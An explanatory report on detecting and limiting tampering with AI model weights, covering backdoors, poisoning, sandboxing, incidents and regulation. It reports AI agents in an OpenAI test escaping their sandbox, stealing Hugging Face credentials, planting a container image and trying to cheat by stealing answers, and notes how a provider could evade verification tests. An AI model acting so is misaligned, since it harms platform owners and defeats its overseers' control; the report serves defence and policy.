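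√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 4.6

The result is nearly four standard deviations too low, which would happen by chance roughly once in 10,000 tests. A real test would use many prompts, so it would need a stricter threshold than 1%. At 1%, about ten of every 1,000 prompts would look suspicious by chance.

Such a test can reveal that a provider has substituted a cheaper model or changed the weights enough to shift many answers. It can't distinguish between the two, and a new system prompt or different randomness settings can also set it off. It misses a backdoor unless a prompt contains the trigger, and a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model. The customer pays for every prompt and needs a machine that can run the trusted copy, so the test can't be used on models whose weights are secret.

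### Limiting the damage

Since an altered model may pass every check, operators also need to limit what it can do. Because the damage from a Lazarus edit depends on the agent's permissions, Zeng and colleagues advise against giving an agent access to passwords, sensitive files or live business systems unless it needs them.

A sandbox runs the agent in an isolated environment and can enforce such limits, including blocking the download of an attacker's script. But blocking downloads makes the agent less useful, because much ordinary programming work involves downloading software. The operator can allow downloads from a short list of trusted sites, though an attacker may then try to place the script on one of them.

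Zeng and colleagues also recommend asking a person to approve an agent's commands, file changes and outgoing data. However, someone who approves hundreds of routine commands a day may stop reading them carefully, so an operator can allow harmless actions automatically and require approval only for those that are hard to undo. Logs of commands, file changes and network connections help investigators find out what the agent did, provided the agent can't edit them.

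These limits are much more effective against harmful actions than against harmful advice, such as telling a patient with chest pain to stay at home, because the model needs no special permission to give a wrong answer.

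## Known incidents and the loss of trust

Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed an attack that altered the weights of a deployed AI system, though several incidents have come close. Semgrep found no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model, and Microsoft had not seen attackers use its neuron-editing method. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks never happen, because few operators check their weights.

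### Insiders at ByteDance and xAI

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for deliberately interfering with model training in a research project. It confirmed the dismissal that October, after rumours that the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with code.

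Altered training code produces bad weights, so the result can resemble direct tampering. But by ByteDance's account, the damage never reached a product.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without permission and bypassed the company's review process. The change did not affect the weights. xAI then published its system prompts so that outsiders could read the instructions. Publishing weights would work poorly as a remedy, because nobody can identify a political opinion by reading the numbers.

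### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on the models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

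The agents did not appear to be trying to alter anyone's model, but they obtained some of the access needed to do it. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access to the platform, and shared them with other agents. If any of those accounts belonged to a model's publisher, an attacker could have replaced a checkpoint under the publisher's real name, whereas PoisonGPT had to rely on a misspelt one. The agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but nobody merged the change into the working code.

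Hugging Face was less firm about its stored models than about its software. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. For public models, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. That could mean it had compared every file with an earlier record, or just that it had found nothing suspicious in the logs, and the company didn't explain which. According to the later timeline that Schneier quotes, the agents accessed five customer datasets, and the attack affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

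Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading such findings too broadly, since the agents had write permissions. A hidden swap is still unlikely because Hugging Face records changes to each repository and identifies large files by their hashes. A replacement made through a stolen account would normally leave a visible entry. To be certain, a publisher can compare the file on the hub with their own copy.

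The agents came closer to tampering inside OpenAI. They put their own container image (a packaged program ready to run) into a company cache under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. Someone could swap a cached checkpoint in much the same way if the server didn't check the checkpoint's signature before loading it. Laboratories that worry about insiders therefore have to count their own AI agents as insiders.

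OpenAI also took a long time to react. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the internet. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July. An attacker who made one small edit to a checkpoint would leave far fewer recorded actions than the thousands these agents left.

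### Outsiders in staff accounts

Researchers from the security firm Hacktron broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July 2026, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) reports that they combined a bug in the software behind OpenAI's help forum with a weakness in its login system. They also reached an internal code repository. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that the attack took under 72 hours.

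CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presents the episode as a sign of how vulnerable the leading laboratories are. That conclusion is fair for staff accounts. But a code repository is not a store of weights, so reaching one doesn't prove that the three researchers could have changed a model.

Another researcher gained access to private model weights by registering a Hugging Face account in the name of a company. Employees who took the account for the official one joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and overwrite all of them.

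### Malicious code and malicious weights

In May 2026 attackers uploaded a fake copy of an OpenAI model to Hugging Face. Hive Security reports that it reached the top of the site's trending list within 18 hours, with more than 244,000 downloads. The repository included a script that fetched a password-stealing program and ran it on Windows computers. The number of victims is unknown.

This was ordinary malware packaged with a model, and the script would have done the same harm alongside any weights. Security software can often recognise such code, and users can avoid most of it by using only safetensors files and refusing to run bundled scripts, but none of these measures protects against malicious weights.

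Victims of the fake OpenAI model had to remove the malware and change their passwords. Users of a model with altered weights would also have to work out which of its answers they had relied on. A count of "malicious models" on a hub may include no models with altered weights, so it is poor evidence of how common such models are.

### What a lender would have to recheck

When an operator discovers that a model's weights have been altered, every answer the model has given since the last clean check is in doubt. Suppose a lender uses a model to decide loan applications. On 1 September, a check finds that the weights in memory match the signed file. On 1 December, the next check finds that they differ. The lender now has reason to doubt all 40,000 decisions the model made between the two checks.

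If the lender kept the exact inputs, it can run all of them through a trusted copy. The results might look like this:

| Original decision | Trusted copy's decision | Applications | What the lender has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Approved | 27,650 | Check the interest rate |
| Declined | Declined | 11,750 | Check the reasons given to the applicant |
| Declined | Approved | 250 | Contact the applicant and reconsider |
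| Approved | Declined | 350 | Review the loan and look for a shared trigger |

Some of the 600 changed decisions may not be due to tampering. A different graphics card or number format can move a few borderline applicants across the cut-off, so the lender should run the trusted copy on the same kind of machine as the original.

Checking a sample would take less work but could easily miss a backdoor. If 20 of the 40,000 applications contained a trigger, a random sample of 500 would miss all 20 about 78% of the time.

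The period in doubt may also be longer than three months. If the September check covered only the file on disk, somebody could have changed the weights in memory at any time since the server last loaded that file. If that was in June, the lender has six months of decisions to redo. It also has to trace where the scores were used, such as in reports to regulators or the training data for its next model. Some of the 250 people it wrongly refused will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and correcting their scores won't undo that.

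A medical chatbot would be much harder to recheck. One different answer from the trusted copy proves little, so someone with medical training has to read the conversations. At three minutes each, 40,000 conversations would take 2,000 hours. The operator may have deleted many of them or have no way to reach the patients, some of whom may already have followed harmful advice, such as staying at home with chest pain.

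### Doubts that nobody can settle

An operator who has found nothing wrong with a model still can't be sure it is safe, because good test scores don't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never came up in the tests. This is true even of models used to investigate attacks. Hugging Face analysed its attackers' logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because commercial models refused to process real attack commands. There is no sign that anything was wrong with GLM-5.2, but the logs contained text the attackers had written, which would be an ideal place for a trigger. A backdoored model could have left important events out of its summary.

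False accusations are hard to answer for the same reason. Suppose a rival claims that the lender's model secretly favours certain applicants. More testing can't disprove that, and a scan might appear to support it, since the Lazarus detector also flagged some clean models. With a signed original, the lender can prove that it runs the weights the developer released, though this doesn't rule out tampering by the developer. If an outside contractor trained the model and kept no records, there may be no trusted version to compare with.

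Uncertainty about whether a model has been tampered with can also help a dishonest operator. A lender whose model discriminates could blame an unknown hacker, and rejected applicants would struggle to prove otherwise unless someone had kept a record of the weights.

### Who is responsible

The EU's AI Act puts the main legal duty on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of pre-trained components used in training ("model poisoning").

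That wording fits a poisoned base model well. A change made in a server's memory probably falls under the general duty to withstand outside attacks. That duty applies less clearly to an engineer who misuses legitimate access, because it refers to unauthorised third parties.

The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk because someone asks it about chest pain, though software sold as a medical device may be. The duty was to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies that use high-risk systems will have to keep their automatic logs for at least six months, which might only just be enough in the lender's case.

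The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including duties to protect them and to report serious incidents. The Next Web notes that the reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Security agencies give more practical advice, but it isn't binding. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised operators to verify the origin and integrity of models with signatures and checksums, and to inspect outside models in an isolated environment before using them. They also recommended storing weights separately from other systems and retesting a model after any modification. Under British-led guidelines from 2023, developers should publish hashes of model files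 as soon as training ends.

AI laboratories' own promises focus on theft. In 2023 leading companies promised the White House that they would protect unreleased weights with cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. Anthropic describes the stricter security standard it introduced in May 2025 as a way to make weights harder to steal. Some of its measures, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, also help against tampering. Its limit on how fast data can leave its systems does not, because a thief has to copy an enormous file out, while an attacker who only wants to alter the model can send in a tiny amount of data.

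California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also report tampering to the state if it leads to death or injury.

### How urgent the problem is

Altered weights are arguably a minor risk, because anyone who can alter them usually has easier attacks available. The known incidents so far support this view. The people behind the fake OpenAI model wanted passwords and used ordinary malware, and whoever changed Grok's behaviour did it with a few lines of text.

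Those who think the problem is urgent point to coding agents with wide permissions, because one altered checkpoint could run the same command on every computer where people install it. AI agents can also now plant backdoors, so this no longer requires an expert. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents collected working credentials that nobody had asked them to find. Nobody has reported an agent both planting a backdoor and collecting credentials unasked, but there is no obvious technical reason why one couldn't.

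For an ordinary company, stolen passwords and malicious code are probably still a bigger danger than tampered weights and deserve funding first. Laboratories and model hubs have more reason to guard against tampering now, because a checkpoint altered there reaches everyone who builds on it. Recording hashes of the weights takes little effort for any of them, but it has to be done before an incident, because a hash computed afterwards describes only the weights the attacker left behind.
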